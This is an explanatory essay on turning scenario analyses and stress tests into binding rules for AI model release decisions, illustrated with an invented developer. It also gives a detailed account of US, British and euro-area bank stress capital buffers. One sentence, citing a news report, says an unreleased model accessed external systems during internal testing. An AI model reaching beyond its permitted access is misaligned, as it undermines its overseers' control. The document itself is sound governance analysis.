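# Tying scenario and stress test results to AI deployment and scaling decisions

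## Scenarios, stress tests and what it means for a result to bind a decision

Scenario analysis and stress testing are methods for working out what would happen to an institution or technical system under severe conditions. Banks and their supervisors rely on them heavily, and much of the standard vocabulary comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and bank supervisors agree on common standards. The Committee's *Stress testing principles* (2018) replaced a 2009 set written to fix weaknesses that the global financial crisis had exposed. Developers of advanced AI models now run similar exercises before releasing a model, and sometimes during training.

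Scenario exercises and stress tests produce findings, such as a loss figure, a count or a chain of events that ends badly. How much a finding affects the decision that follows depends on the arrangement connecting the two. If a stress test shows that a deep recession would wipe out half a bank's capital, the board may be free to pay the dividend anyway, or the rules may require it to stop the payment. An AI company faces the same choice of arrangements when it learns something bad about its newest model.

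This section illustrates its terms with an invented AI developer, Larkfield, which has nearly finished training a model named Heron and wants to sell it.

### Three exercises

In a scenario analysis, people work out in detail how a chain of events would unfold and what harm it would do, without having to run the model. Larkfield's staff might start with a criminal gang that opens a paid Heron account and goes after a group of hospitals. The gang has Heron write emails to the hospitals' finance staff, and one employee reveals a password. Heron then helps the gang find the server that holds the patient records, and the gang encrypts them and demands money. For each step, the staff estimate how far the gang would have got without Heron, how long the hospitals would be disrupted and what that would do to patients.

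A scenario exercise produces a narrative with estimates attached. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory and bank stress testing*, a survey of bank and supervisor practices, describes scenarios as coherent and credible narratives that are "not necessarily forecasts". Larkfield's staff claim only that a gang's attack on the hospitals would go roughly as their scenario describes, not that one will happen. Choosing which scenario to work out is a separate task. One bank in the survey gathers proposals from experts across the organisation into a long list, places them on a heat map by expected loss and probability, and quantifies only the few that remain.

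A stress test measures how an institution or system holds up under a severe scenario chosen in advance. Larkfield hires twenty skilled attackers, gives them two weeks and a stock of stolen customer accounts, and sets them forty break-in exercises on copies of ordinary company networks. Heron's safeguards are on, so the attackers have to get past them before it will help. Larkfield fixes these conditions before the test begins. The result is the number of exercises the team completes with Heron's help.

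The usual standard for such a scenario is "severe but plausible". The Committee adds that plausibility need not come as a probability; expert judgement will do. In banking the two terms overlap, since the Committee counts scenario analysis as one form of stress testing. The line worth keeping is that a scenario analysis yields an account of what would happen, whereas a stress test yields a measurement. (Banks also run sensitivity analyses, which change one factor and tell no story. Giving the attackers three weeks instead of two would be one.)

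A reverse stress test starts with a failure and works back to the conditions that would produce it. Larkfield's staff assume that a stranger has a copy of Heron's weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model and let anyone who has them run it. A download of that size should have set off an alarm, so someone must have silenced it, and the thief must have found a usable login. The staff then find a contractor's account that nobody closed when the contract ended and an alarm that the operations team mutes during weekend maintenance, each of which had seemed minor on its own.

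Banks do reverse stress testing more formally. One bank in the Committee's survey finds how far each type of risk, taken separately, would have to move to push capital below the regulatory minimum. It then weights and combines those movements and looks for events that could cause the combination. Nearly three quarters of the surveyed banks run reverse tests regularly, although few supervisors require them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve staff members writing in a personal capacity, assesses which bank risk management tools carry over to AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions as well as giving answers. It rates reverse stress testing as more important for agents than for banks, because the method steers effort towards prevention. But a reverse test produces a list of conditions, which is hard to turn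 into a rule, and its main use is to supply scenarios for the next stress test.

### The decisions at stake

Larkfield must make several decisions about Heron at different times. It must decide whether to start the training run and then, for months, whether to continue it. Its engineers will want to write code with the model long before any customer sees it, so internal use is a separate decision, which outsiders rarely see. Larkfield then decides whether to release the model publicly and, if so, who may use it, for which tasks and with which filters. After release, it may decide at any point to withdraw the model.

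A test has to be run before the decision it is supposed to govern. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports that developers' policies typically schedule tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. When Larkfield decides whether to start training, there is no model yet to test, so a rule for that decision has to rely on other evidence, such as a test of the previous model or of Larkfield's own security. Scenario analysis is the only one of the three exercises that can easily be applied to a model that hasn't been built.

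A rule for one decision does not automatically cover the others. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies the company's risk process to models deployed to outsiders. It covers internally used models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The decisions also differ in how easily a company can reverse them. A developer can interrupt training and resume it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it strengthened safeguards. A developer can also cut off customers who buy access through its servers, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

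### The five parts of a binding link

A binding link is a rule fixed in advance under which a given test result brings about a given decision unless somebody uses a stated exception. It has five parts, and Larkfield's rule for selling its models fills them in like this:

| Part | Larkfield's rule |
|---|---|
| A quantity the test yields | The number of exercises, out of forty, that the hired attackers complete with the model's help |
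| A trigger | Four or more |
| A prescribed consequence | Larkfield sells access to vetted customers only, and screening software checks every conversation, until a repeat test gives three or fewer |
| A rule on waivers | The board may lift the consequence for one model for up to thirty days, by a two-thirds vote, and publishes its reasons the same day |
| A rule on amendment | The board may change the rule on ninety days' public notice; the change governs only tests that begin after the notice runs out |

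The quantity can be an outside reviewer's yes or no instead of a number, so long as two people with the same record would agree on what the result was. The hospital scenario does not meet this condition, because the staff make the estimates themselves and can revise them if they dislike the conclusion.

The trigger is the measured value or finding at which the rule takes effect, and Larkfield has to fix it before anyone has seen a result. The Basel Committee similarly wants supervisors to tell banks before an exercise how they mean to use its results. A rule can bind Larkfield and still have a poor trigger, because the count of successful attacks is rather noisy. Suppose that attackers would succeed one time in ten over a very long run of independent exercises. Forty exercises would still produce three successes or fewer about 42 percent of the time, and Heron would not set off the trigger.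 If one in ten is the level that worries Larkfield, it needs a lower trigger or more exercises.

A prescribed consequence names an act, so people can later check whether Larkfield did it. "Appropriate measures" would not qualify. The Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026), the current consolidated text of the principles, shows how a threshold can exist without a prescribed consequence. Supervisors' tests may involve hurdle rates, which are capital levels that a bank should still meet after the projected losses. When a bank's results reveal a deficiency, supervisors "should also consider the appropriate supervisory responses", which may mean more capital, less risk or better risk management, depending on the supervisor's approach. US rules do prescribe a consequence for large banks through the stress capital buffer, extra capital whose size depends partly on a bank's losses in the Federal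 Reserve's test.

Waivers and amendments are easy to confuse, since either can end with Heron on open sale. A waiver lets the company skip the consequence in one case, but the rule stands for the next model. An amendment changes the rule itself. A company needs a provision for each, because a strict rule on waivers does little if the board can quickly rewrite the trigger. The rule on waivers can be that none are allowed. If a company has no rule on them, whoever is in charge probably grants them informally.

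AI developers' if-then commitments centre on a trigger and a consequence. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes a form in which a developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not.

### Four grades of force

If the attackers complete six of the forty exercises, how much that result binds the decision depends on which of four grades of link connects the two.

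Where the result is advisory, a report goes to Larkfield's chief executive, who may act on it or leave it in a drawer. This is the ordinary condition of stress tests. The third Basel principle is that banks should use stress testing as a risk management tool and "to inform business decisions", and the Committee's survey gives an idea of what that amounts to. Asked to pick the five most important uses of their results, 96 percent of banks named business and capital planning and just as many named setting or monitoring risk appetite and limits. Only 30 percent named strategic business decisions, and 2 percent named pricing. (With five choices allowed, a low figure means that a use ranked low, and some of the other banks may well do it too.)

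If the result is answerable, the chief executive must consider it and reply in writing within a set time, such as two weeks, explaining what she will do and why. She may still put Heron on open sale, but the duty to answer has some value because a written answer can embarrass her later.

At the next grade, the result determines the decision by default. A result of six out of forty restricts Heron to vetted customers unless the board overrides the restriction and gives reasons. This is stronger than a duty to answer, because Heron stays restricted if the board is too divided, busy or nervous to act. But the strength of this grade depends on the conditions for an override. If the executive who wants the release can grant one alone and keep her reasons inside the company, the rule in practice only requires her to write them down.

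At the strongest grade, the result triggers the decision automatically. For example, Larkfield's account system might refuse every unvetted customer until the test register holds a result of three or fewer, with no vote or memo. Nobody then needs the courage to enforce the rule, but an error in the test directly affects the decision. The Basel Committee tells banks and authorities to keep the limits of their tests in mind when they use results, including doubts about the models and the scenario's relevance. An automatic rule has no step at which anyone could do this, so whoever writes it has to deal with those doubts beforehand, when choosing the quantity and trigger.

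Only the default and automatic grades are binding links. The other two leave the decision where it was.

A case from the Committee's survey shows how easy it is to misplace an arrangement on this scale. A bank ran a stress test on a proposed property investment, which indicated that rental risks, together with the risk that the developer would fail to pay, exceeded the risk appetite set by management. The board turned the investment down. The bank then wrote into its business strategy that any further real estate investment must be stress tested under a scenario of 20 percent vacancies and one month in which all rent goes unpaid. The bank must therefore run the test and cannot pick a gentler scenario for a project it likes. But the result remains advisory, because nothing in the Committee's account obliges the board to refuse an investment that does badly in the test.

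### Risk appetite statements, safety cases and forecasts

Of the documents a company may already have, a risk appetite statement comes closest to a binding link. *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, describes it as a written account of the total amount and types of risk that a firm will accept, or avoid, in pursuit of its business aims. The statement should contain numbers, and the firm should put it through scenario and stress tests where that applies, so it can specify both a quantity and a threshold. But the stated purpose of the testing is that the firm "understands what events might push" it over the threshold. The Board also lets a business unit's limit rise, with approval, as long as the firm as a whole stays within its appetite. Larkfield could declare that it accepts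 at most a small chance each year of contributing to a billion-dollar cyberattack. Six successes out of forty would then start a discussion about whether the company was still within its appetite, and people could argue either side in good faith.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, takes this definition from a British defence standard. A safety case has three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) refers to a system that is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context", which ties the claim to the release decision, but the case does not make that decision. AISI presents safety cases as a way to inform an organisation's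 decisions, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) discusses what would still have to happen before they could inform decisions substantially.

A safety case and a rule can work together. Larkfield might adopt a rule that it will not release a model until an outside reviewer has accepted its safety case. The reviewer's verdict is then the quantity the rule depends on, and a refusal is the trigger. The reviewer bases the verdict on the reasoning in the safety case, and the rule makes that verdict binding.

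A forecast is a claim about how likely something is. Larkfield's analysts might put the chance that a gang uses some AI model against a hospital within two years at 70 percent. The stress test instead records what the attackers managed under conditions that Larkfield imposed and that may never occur, so it gives no such probability. A forecast also has no consequence unless somebody attaches one. Keeping forecasts separate from rules is useful because people who disagree badly about the future can still agree on a rule, as the Carnegie Endowment's primer points out for if-then commitments. Someone who expects a dangerous capability next year and someone who thinks it will never arrive can both sign such a commitment. The second person just expects the rule to require little beyond running the tests.

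### Four hard cases

Definitions tend to look fine until something untidy happens, so here are four untidy things that could happen to Larkfield.

The attackers complete six exercises, and the result reaches the board on Monday. On Thursday the board raises the trigger from four to eight, and on Friday sales wants to open Heron to everyone. The rule in the table prevents this because the change applies only to tests that begin after ninety days' notice. The old trigger still applies to Monday's result, so Heron goes only to vetted customers. All five parts of the rule held. If the board thinks the result was a fluke, it can use the waiver, which is public and lasts thirty days. If Larkfield opens the model without a waiver, it breaks its rule, and anyone who has read the rule can point that out.

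If Larkfield replaced the amendment row with the kind of sentence developers actually publish, its Thursday vote would break no rule. METR notes that the policies it compared may change as developers learn more about the risks, and OpenAI writes that it will update its framework "as our processes and regulatory requirements change". Those statements are sensible, but they permit amendments without restricting them. With that wording, the trigger would fail too, because Larkfield could change it after seeing the result. Some hurried changes make rules stricter, however. eWeek reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules during the August pause and tightening controls on its research systems after an unreleased model had accessed external systems in internal testing. A ninety-day wait would also delay a stricter trigger, so Larkfield would do better to require notice only for changes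 that weaken the rule.

In the next case the result is inconclusive. The attackers complete three exercises, but the copied networks crash in nine others, whose outcomes are unknown, so the true count lies somewhere between three and twelve. If the attackers had succeeded at the same rate in those nine as in the other thirty-one, the chance of at least one more success, enough to meet the trigger, would have been about 60 percent. The trigger, the consequence and both rules on exceptions are intact, but they can't be applied because the test did not produce the quantity they depend on.

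Larkfield's rule has no provision for a missing number, so in practice the release team will treat it as a pass. Setting a default would fix this, but each option has a drawback. If a missing result counts as meeting the trigger, a broken test rig can delay a harmless product for weeks. If it counts as a pass, Larkfield has a reason to run its tests badly. The first error costs money and the second may do much more damage, which is an argument for counting a missing result as meeting the trigger whenever the test concerns severe harm. The Carnegie Endowment's primer proposes a buffer, under which the consequence applies once tests suggest that the dangerous capability is fairly near. That helps when tests are only approximate, but not when a test produced no result. Banks sometimes fill such gaps with what the Basel Committee calls model overlays, which are adjustments based on expert judgement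 or other models. Larkfield could do the same, provided that the people who make the adjustments do not work for the sales department.

The precautionary case is stranger because Larkfield gets the outcome that the rule was written to secure. Halfway through the two weeks, the attackers are doing better than anyone expected. Without waiting for the end, the head of safety restricts Heron to vetted customers and switches on the screening software, though nobody has shown that the trigger was met. By the definition, the link has not bound Larkfield, because no result brought the decision about. The quantity did not exist yet and the trigger had not fired. The head of safety made a judgement, probably a good one, and used the rule as a ready-made list of safeguards. The episode doesn't prove that Larkfield's rule works, since a less careful person in the same job could have waited.

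If a company adds safeguards by judgement, it can also remove them by judgement, perhaps during a bad sales quarter. Larkfield could prevent this by stating that once the safeguards are on, for whatever reason, only a result of three or fewer removes them. The result would then bind the decision to remove the safeguards, even though it had not bound the decision to add them. If the rule itself included the head of safety's early warning, say two successes in the first week, that warning would be an ordinary trigger and the case would not be precautionary.

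In the last case, the test finishes after release. Larkfield puts Heron on open sale on 3 March because a competitor has just launched something similar. The attackers finish on 20 March with five successes, so the quantity has been measured and the trigger is met. The consequence only partly holds. Larkfield can still confine Heron to vetted customers by withdrawing it from everyone else, but it has already sold the model openly for seventeen days, and the result played no part in the decision to release it. If Larkfield had published the weights, the consequence would have failed entirely, because Larkfield could no longer have restricted access.

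A late stress test result is much worse for an AI developer than for a bank. If the test shows too little capital, the bank can raise more or stop paying dividends, and money that arrives late still covers losses. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent of capital, partly because some of the harm they do is irreversible. Nobody can undo the leak of a stolen dataset, and holding a reserve against it does not help. Testing after release still makes sense, because models acquire new tools and attackers learn, but such a test needs a written consequence, such as cutting off unvetted accounts within two days. For the release itself, Larkfield also needs a clause barring the sale of any model that has no result.

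## How US bank stress results set capital and limit payouts

An AI developer such as Larkfield needs a clause for models that have no test result, and US banking rules have one for banks. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Capital conservation buffer, countercyclical capital buffer amount, and GSIB surcharge* requires a large bank that has not yet received a stress capital buffer from the Federal Reserve to hold one of 2.5 percent until it does. That is also the smallest buffer any large bank can have, so a bank with no result gets the same buffer as a bank with a good one.

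The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the country's large banking groups and stress tests those with $100 billion or more in assets. A formula turns each bank's projected losses into a capital requirement, and a table limits what the bank may pay out if its actual capital falls short. The test never forbids a payment by itself. A bank can do badly in it, be assigned a large capital buffer and still pay dividends because it has more capital than required.

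### From a recession on paper to a buffer

The test measures how a bank's CET1 ratio changes. CET1, or common equity tier 1, is the highest-quality capital and consists mainly of shareholders' equity. The ratio is CET1 as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier loans and securities more heavily than safe ones. A bank with $24 billion of CET1 and $200 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 12 percent.

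Each year the Federal Reserve writes a "severely adverse" scenario. The 2026 scenario is a global recession in which US unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices fall by 39 percent (Federal Reserve, 2026). Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden shock to market prices, and banks with substantial trading or custody operations must assume that their largest counterparty defaults.

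The Federal Reserve then runs its own models to project each bank's losses, revenues and expenses over nine quarters. One commenter on the rule that created the buffer wanted the banks' models to set it, subject to review. The final rule, the Federal Reserve's *Regulations Q and YY* (2020), kept the supervisor's models. It also requires the projections to assume that each bank's assets stay level throughout. Critics objected that balance sheets have grown in past periods of stress. The Federal Reserve replied that the assumption keeps the test simple and discourages banks from planning to get through a recession by lending less.

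The scenario's details affect the results considerably, sometimes in opposite directions. Interest rates fell less in the 2026 scenario than in the previous year's, according to the Federal Reserve's report on the results (2026). The smaller drop reduced projected gains on securities that banks hold available for sale, which lowered capital, but it also raised the income that banks earn on lending.

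The models produce a CET1 ratio for every quarter, and the formula uses the lowest. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) sets it out in words that reduce to this, with everything in percent:

> buffer = the larger of 2.5 and [ (A − B) + 100 × D ÷ W ]

A is the bank's actual CET1 ratio at the end of the previous year, and B is the lowest ratio the models project. D is the total common dividends, in dollars, that the bank plans to pay in the fourth through seventh quarters of the nine-quarter projection, and W is its risk-weighted assets in the quarter when B occurs.

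Suppose a bank's capital ratio starts at 12.0 percent and falls to 9.6 percent in the stress test models, a drop of 2.4 percentage points. The bank plans to pay $300 million in dividends in each of the four quarters, or $1.2 billion in total, which is 0.6 percent of its $200 billion in risk-weighted assets at the low point. Adding the two gives a buffer of 3.0 percent. If the ratio had fallen by only 1.5 points, the sum would have been 2.1 percent, and the buffer would have been 2.5 percent, the minimum.

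The Federal Reserve kept the dividend term because many banks had gone on paying out during the 2008 crisis without thinking hard about what a long downturn would do to them. It also hoped to offset a tendency for requirements to loosen in good times, when dividends are usually high. Several commenters had called the term unnecessary because the payout limits already restrain dividends when capital runs low, and the bank doesn't lose the dividend money in the scenario. The term uses the fourth to seventh quarters because they cover the same twelve months for which the buffer normally applies. A bank submits its plan by 5 April and the nine quarters begin in January, so these four run from October to the following September.

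Under the 2023 edition of the regulation, the Federal Reserve tells each bank its buffer by 30 June. Within two business days, the bank must check whether its planned payouts for the four quarters starting 1 October would stay within the new limits if the economy develops as the bank expects, and reduce the payouts if they would not. The bank has fifteen days to ask for reconsideration. The Federal Reserve sets the final buffer by 31 August, and it takes effect on 1 October. The smaller of the large banks normally get a new stress calculation only every second year.

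The 2.5 percent floor weakens the link between stress results and capital requirements for many banks. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a table published in June, shows a buffer of 2.5 percent for fourteen of its 33 companies, two of which have that buffer because no test had yet informed it. For the other twelve, including JPMorgan Chase, a better result would not lower the buffer, and a somewhat worse one might not raise it. At the high end, DB USA, a subsidiary of Deutsche Bank, has a buffer of 11.5 percent.

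### What Goldman Sachs could pay out

The same June table lists three requirements for the investment bank Goldman Sachs: a minimum CET1 ratio of 4.5 percent, which is the same for every bank, a stress capital buffer of 3.4 percent, and a surcharge of 3.5 percent for being one of the world's systemically important banks. They add up to 11.4 percent. The 6.9 percent above the minimum is the bank's buffer requirement.

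While its ratio stays above 11.4 percent, Goldman Sachs faces no payout limit under this rule. Once the ratio drops to that level or below, the question is how much of the 6.9 points remains. The regulation divides the buffer into quarters and allows a smaller payout in each one:

| CET1 ratio | Capital above the 4.5 minimum | Share of the 6.9 requirement | Most it may pay out, as a share of eligible income |
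|---|---|---|---|
| 10.4 | 5.9 | 86% | 60% |
| 9.0 | 4.5 | 65% | 40% |
| 7.0 | 2.5 | 36% | 20% |
| 6.0 | 1.5 | 22% | 0% |

The steps fall at ratios of 9.675, 7.95 and 6.225 percent. Falling into the buffer restricts payouts but doesn't breach the minimum, which Goldman Sachs would still meet at every ratio in the table. The profit the bank can't pay out helps to rebuild its capital. The limit covers dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses together, so managers who let capital fall put their own bonuses at risk as well as shareholders' dividends.

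"Eligible income" here means what the regulation calls eligible retained income. It is the larger of two figures. The first is the bank's net income over the past four quarters minus what it has already paid out, and the second is its average quarterly net income over the same period. If Goldman Sachs had earned $4 billion in each of those quarters and paid out all of it, the first figure would be zero and the second $4 billion. At a CET1 ratio of 10.4 percent, it could then pay out 60 percent of $4 billion, or $2.4 billion, in the current quarter. At 9.0 percent the cap would be $1.6 billion, and at 7.0 percent it would be $0.8 billion.

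Before 2020 the rule used only the first figure. When the Federal Reserve proposed to let the test set the buffer, commenters pointed out that the combination could stop a healthy bank from paying out anything. Banks tend to pay out everything they earn in good years, and a bank that had done so could fall just below its requirement when a new test result raised its buffer. The 2020 rule brought in the average for banks with a slight shortfall. The regulation as it stood in August 2026 lets a bank use whichever figure is larger, however deep the shortfall. A bank that has kept half of the $16 billion in the example has a higher eligible income, $8 billion.

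The example leaves out several parts of the rule. It also compares the bank's tier 1 and total capital, which include instruments other than common equity, with their own minimums, and uses the smallest of the three margins. The most systemically important banks have a separate buffer based on total exposure without risk weights, and the largest banks also calculate risk-weighted assets by a second method. The strictest resulting payout ratio applies. The example also sets the countercyclical buffer at zero. The Federal Reserve can raise this buffer to as much as 2.5 percent when risks build up across the financial system, and other countries' versions apply to a bank's lending there. A bank that is short of its stress capital buffer and has negative eligible income cannot pay out anything, even if the table would allow it.

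A bank can exceed these limits only with permission from the Board, the Federal Reserve's governing body. The Board may grant this if the bank asks and the Board finds that the payout "would not be contrary to the purposes of this section" or to the bank's safety and soundness. In the terms used for Larkfield, this is a rule on waivers, and the bank cannot grant the waiver to itself. The clause sets no time limit and does not require the Board to publish a reason. The Federal Reserve calls its payout limits automatic, and they do take effect without a vote, but the waiver makes them a default that the Board can override.

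### How the link became automatic

When the Federal Reserve ran its first big stress test in 2009, no standing rule tied future tests to future capital requirements. Michael Barr, now a Federal Reserve governor, was at the Treasury at the time. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), he describes the test as an ad hoc measure, taken "in the heat of battle" to reverse a loss of confidence in US banks. Supervisors estimated what the nineteen largest banks would lose if the economy got worse, and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total within six months. The results had force because of the crisis and because officials were ready to act on them.

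The second stage turned the exercise into a yearly review, the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review. According to the Federal Reserve's *Capital Plan and Stress Test Rules* (2014), every banking group with $50 billion or more in assets had to submit a capital plan describing how it assessed its capital needs and listing every dividend, buyback and share issue it intended over nine quarters. According to the Federal Reserve's *Application of the Revised Capital Framework to the Capital Plan*, each group also had to explain how it would keep a ratio close to today's CET1 ratio above 5 percent under stress.

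The Federal Reserve could object to a plan if the bank could not show that its capital would stay above the minimums in the scenario. It could also object on qualitative grounds, which at the largest and most complex banks covered weaknesses in how the bank identified and measured its risks. An objection kept the bank from making the payouts it had planned. The quantitative test was demanding because the Federal Reserve assumed that a bank would go on making all its planned dividends and buybacks through the recession. Banks therefore had to hold enough capital in advance to cover nine quarters of payouts, which the Federal Reserve called having to "pre-fund" them.

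This review came close to a binding link between stress results and payouts, but it gave only one verdict a year. Near the minimum ratio, a small difference in a bank's result could decide whether it passed or risked having its whole plan rejected. Another rule already required every large bank to hold a fixed buffer of 2.5 percent, with payout limits that tightened as capital fell. The Federal Reserve had developed the two systems separately, and by 2018 it regarded parts of them as redundant.

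The final rule took effect in May 2020, two years after the proposal, and the first stress capital buffers applied from 1 October that year. The Federal Reserve replaced the fixed 2.5 percent buffer with one based on each bank's stress test result. It also abolished the quantitative objection, having already narrowed the qualitative one in 2019. The capital level at which payout limits began had been the same for every bank, but now depended on each bank's own projected losses.

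The change made the link more automatic and in some respects gentler. The tests now assumed four quarters of dividends and no buybacks, instead of nine quarters of both. Some commenters opposed this because certain banks had kept paying dividends and buying back shares well into the last crisis. Banks could also pay out more than they had planned without asking permission, as long as they stayed within the limits. The Federal Reserve gave up its yearly say over individual plans and relied instead on a rule that applies every quarter.

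### The year the result did not count

On 4 February 2026 the Board voted to keep every stress capital buffer unchanged until 2027. It had already opened its models to public comment, and Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said waiting would give the Federal Reserve "the opportunity to correct any deficiencies" in the models before using them to set new requirements.

The Federal Reserve still ran the 2026 test. The models projected losses of nearly $708 billion across the 32 banks. In the projections, the banks' combined CET1 ratio fell from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent, then recovered to 12.7 percent by early 2028, and every bank stayed above its minimums. The 1.6-point drop was smaller than in recent years. These results would ordinarily have reset the buffers in October. Instead, Goldman Sachs keeps its 3.4 percent buffer from 2025, and eight banks that did not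 take part in that year's test keep buffers based on 2024 results.

Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented from the freeze. He argued that the Board's standard practice under its own rules was to update requirements with the current year's test, and that the freeze left buffers at "outdated levels". He also dissented over the test itself, arguing that the Board had made model changes that softened it and left out others that would have kept it realistic.

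*DFAST 2026*, an analysis by the data service Risk Quantum, found that 23 of the 30 banks with a comparable earlier result lost less capital in the 2026 test than in their previous one, and that the freeze kept sixteen banks from receiving lower buffers. First Citizens, which had the 2.5 percent buffer given to newcomers, avoided a higher one. Barr's objection still applies, because a buffer that is too high for a bank's current risks is as out of date as one that is too low. If he is right that the test had become easier, the sixteen banks would have received lower buffers partly for that reason.

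The regulation binds banks tightly but left the Board room to freeze their buffers. In the 2023 edition, the deadline for telling banks their buffers and the October start date both apply "unless otherwise determined by the Board", and an existing buffer remains in force until a new one replaces it. The announcement of the freeze cites no particular clause. In Larkfield's terms, the freeze falls between a waiver and an amendment. The formula stayed in place and the payout limits kept operating at the old levels, but the Board suspended, for every bank at once, the step that carries a new test result into the requirement.

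On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) announced final rules meant to make the test more transparent and the requirements less volatile. The Board approved them 6–1 (Campbell, 2026). TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, describes the rules. The Board will invite public comment every year on the scenarios and on any material changes to the models. Banks with large trading books will face two market shocks a year, and the more damaging one will count. From 2028, the buffer will use the average of a bank's two most recent test results, provided it took part in both years. Starting in 2028 ensures that the average includes only results from models that have been through public comment.

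The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut year-to-year swings in requirements by about half, with no material effect on their overall level. Averaging two years of results would by itself roughly halve the swings if results varied independently from year to year. For example, if a bank's result is 2 percent for two years and 4 percent in the third, its buffer without averaging jumps from the 2.5 percent floor to 4 percent. With averaging, it rises to 3 percent, and reaches 4 percent only if the bad result repeats. This makes it easier for a bank to plan its dividends, but it also means that when a test uncovers a new danger, the requirement covers only part of it in the first year.

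Barr voted against the rules, warning that they would significantly weaken the test and therefore the banks' resilience. When the Board proposed the disclosure package, Barr (2025) argued in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that banks which know the models and scenarios can game them, and that the test would become "an ossified exercise" giving false comfort. The Federal Reserve had itself raised this concern in 2020, when commenters asked it to publish scenarios for comment. It listed among the drawbacks the risk that banks would adjust their books to look better on the test and the loss of its own flexibility to respond to new risks.

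Banks also have a strong case for being able to see and dispute the models. A model that sets a bank's capital requirement works much like a regulation, and it limits what the bank can pay its shareholders. Barr's concern and the banks' complaint both arise because the results are binding. If the results were only advisory, banks would gain much less by gaming the models and would have less reason to challenge them.

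### Looser links in Britain and the euro area

British and euro-area supervisors also use stress results to help set capital, but without a formula that automatically limits payouts. In Britain the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's bank supervisor, uses stress tests to help set a buffer for each bank. Supervisors apply judgement to the figure and normally keep it confidential. A bank that draws on this buffer has to explain why and agree on a plan to rebuild it, but it does not automatically lose the right to pay a dividend.

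The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest euro-area banks, gives each bank "Pillar 2 guidance", the amount of capital it expects the bank to hold above its binding requirements. The bank's fall in capital in the stress test places it in a band, and supervisors then adjust the figure for its circumstances. The guidance is not legally binding. If a bank falls below it, the central bank looks into why and decides case by case what to ask for. Both jurisdictions also have legal buffers with automatic payout limits, much like the American ones, but no formula uses a bank's own stress result to set them.

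On Larkfield's scale, these arrangements fall between a duty to answer and a default. A supervisor who distrusts a result can allow for that when setting the figure, an advantage the US rule gave up in 2020. The drawback is that an outsider can't easily tell whether a bad result changed anything.

The British rule on reverse stress testing gives banks even more discretion. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's rulebook, a bank must identify a range of circumstances that would make its business plan unviable and assess how likely they are. If the risk of failure is unacceptably high, the bank must adopt effective arrangements, systems or other measures to prevent or mitigate it. This requirement is binding, but the bank judges what is "unacceptably high" by its own risk appetite and chooses the measures. A bank that finds it would fail if its main payment system went down for a week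 might build a second system, buy insurance or write a contingency plan, and each could count as mitigation. The rule does not tie the result to a capital requirement or a limit on dividends.

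## What the link did for banks and to the tests

US supervisors have tied stress test results to bank capital in various forms since 2009, long enough for economists to study the effects. Banks changed their planning, shareholder payouts and lending. They also learned to prepare for the tests and eventually challenged them in court.

### Capital raised since 2009

Barr recounts that nine of the ten banks that had to raise a combined $75 billion after the 2009 test got the money from private investors within the six months allowed. *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues, 2018) reports that the tenth came under government control and later returned to private ownership. Bank share prices recovered after the results came out in May, and the price of insuring large banks' debt against default fell to levels last seen before the worst of the crisis.

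These figures can't show that the order to raise capital was responsible for the success. Supervisors also published each bank's projected losses, which investors had been unable to estimate themselves. The government had already invested just under $190 billion in eighteen of the nineteen banks, and a bank that couldn't find investors could ask for more. Barr says this backstop "played a big role in the success". Anyone buying bank shares that summer could assume that the government wouldn't abandon the bank. The same order without public money behind it might have frightened investors off.

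Since the crisis, large banks' common equity has risen from roughly 5 percent of risk-weighted assets to 12 percent or more. Barr says the tests contributed directly to that rise. The size of their contribution is hard to determine, as Kohn and Liang (2019) explain in *Understanding the Effects of the U.S. Stress Tests*. Over the same years, the international rules known as Basel III raised capital requirements, the biggest banks became subject to an additional surcharge, and bankers who had just lived through 2008 had their own reasons for caution.

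Kohn and Liang therefore looked for a pattern that ordinary capital rules would not produce. Between 2014 and 2018 the economy was growing and loans were getting safer, which usually lowers capital needs. But the capital that banks had to be able to lose in the yearly review rose from about 5 percent of risk-weighted assets to 6.25 percent. At the eight largest banks, the increase came mainly from the rule that banks had to pre-fund their planned dividends and buybacks, which kept growing. Little of it came from bigger projected losses. Actual buybacks at those banks rose from about 0.5 percent of risk-weighted assets to 1.4 percent.

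So the clearest sign of the tests' effect in the capital figures comes from the pre-funding of payouts. Kohn and Liang warned that cutting this pre-funding substantially would lose much of the benefit. The Federal Reserve made such a cut the following year, when it introduced the stress capital buffer.

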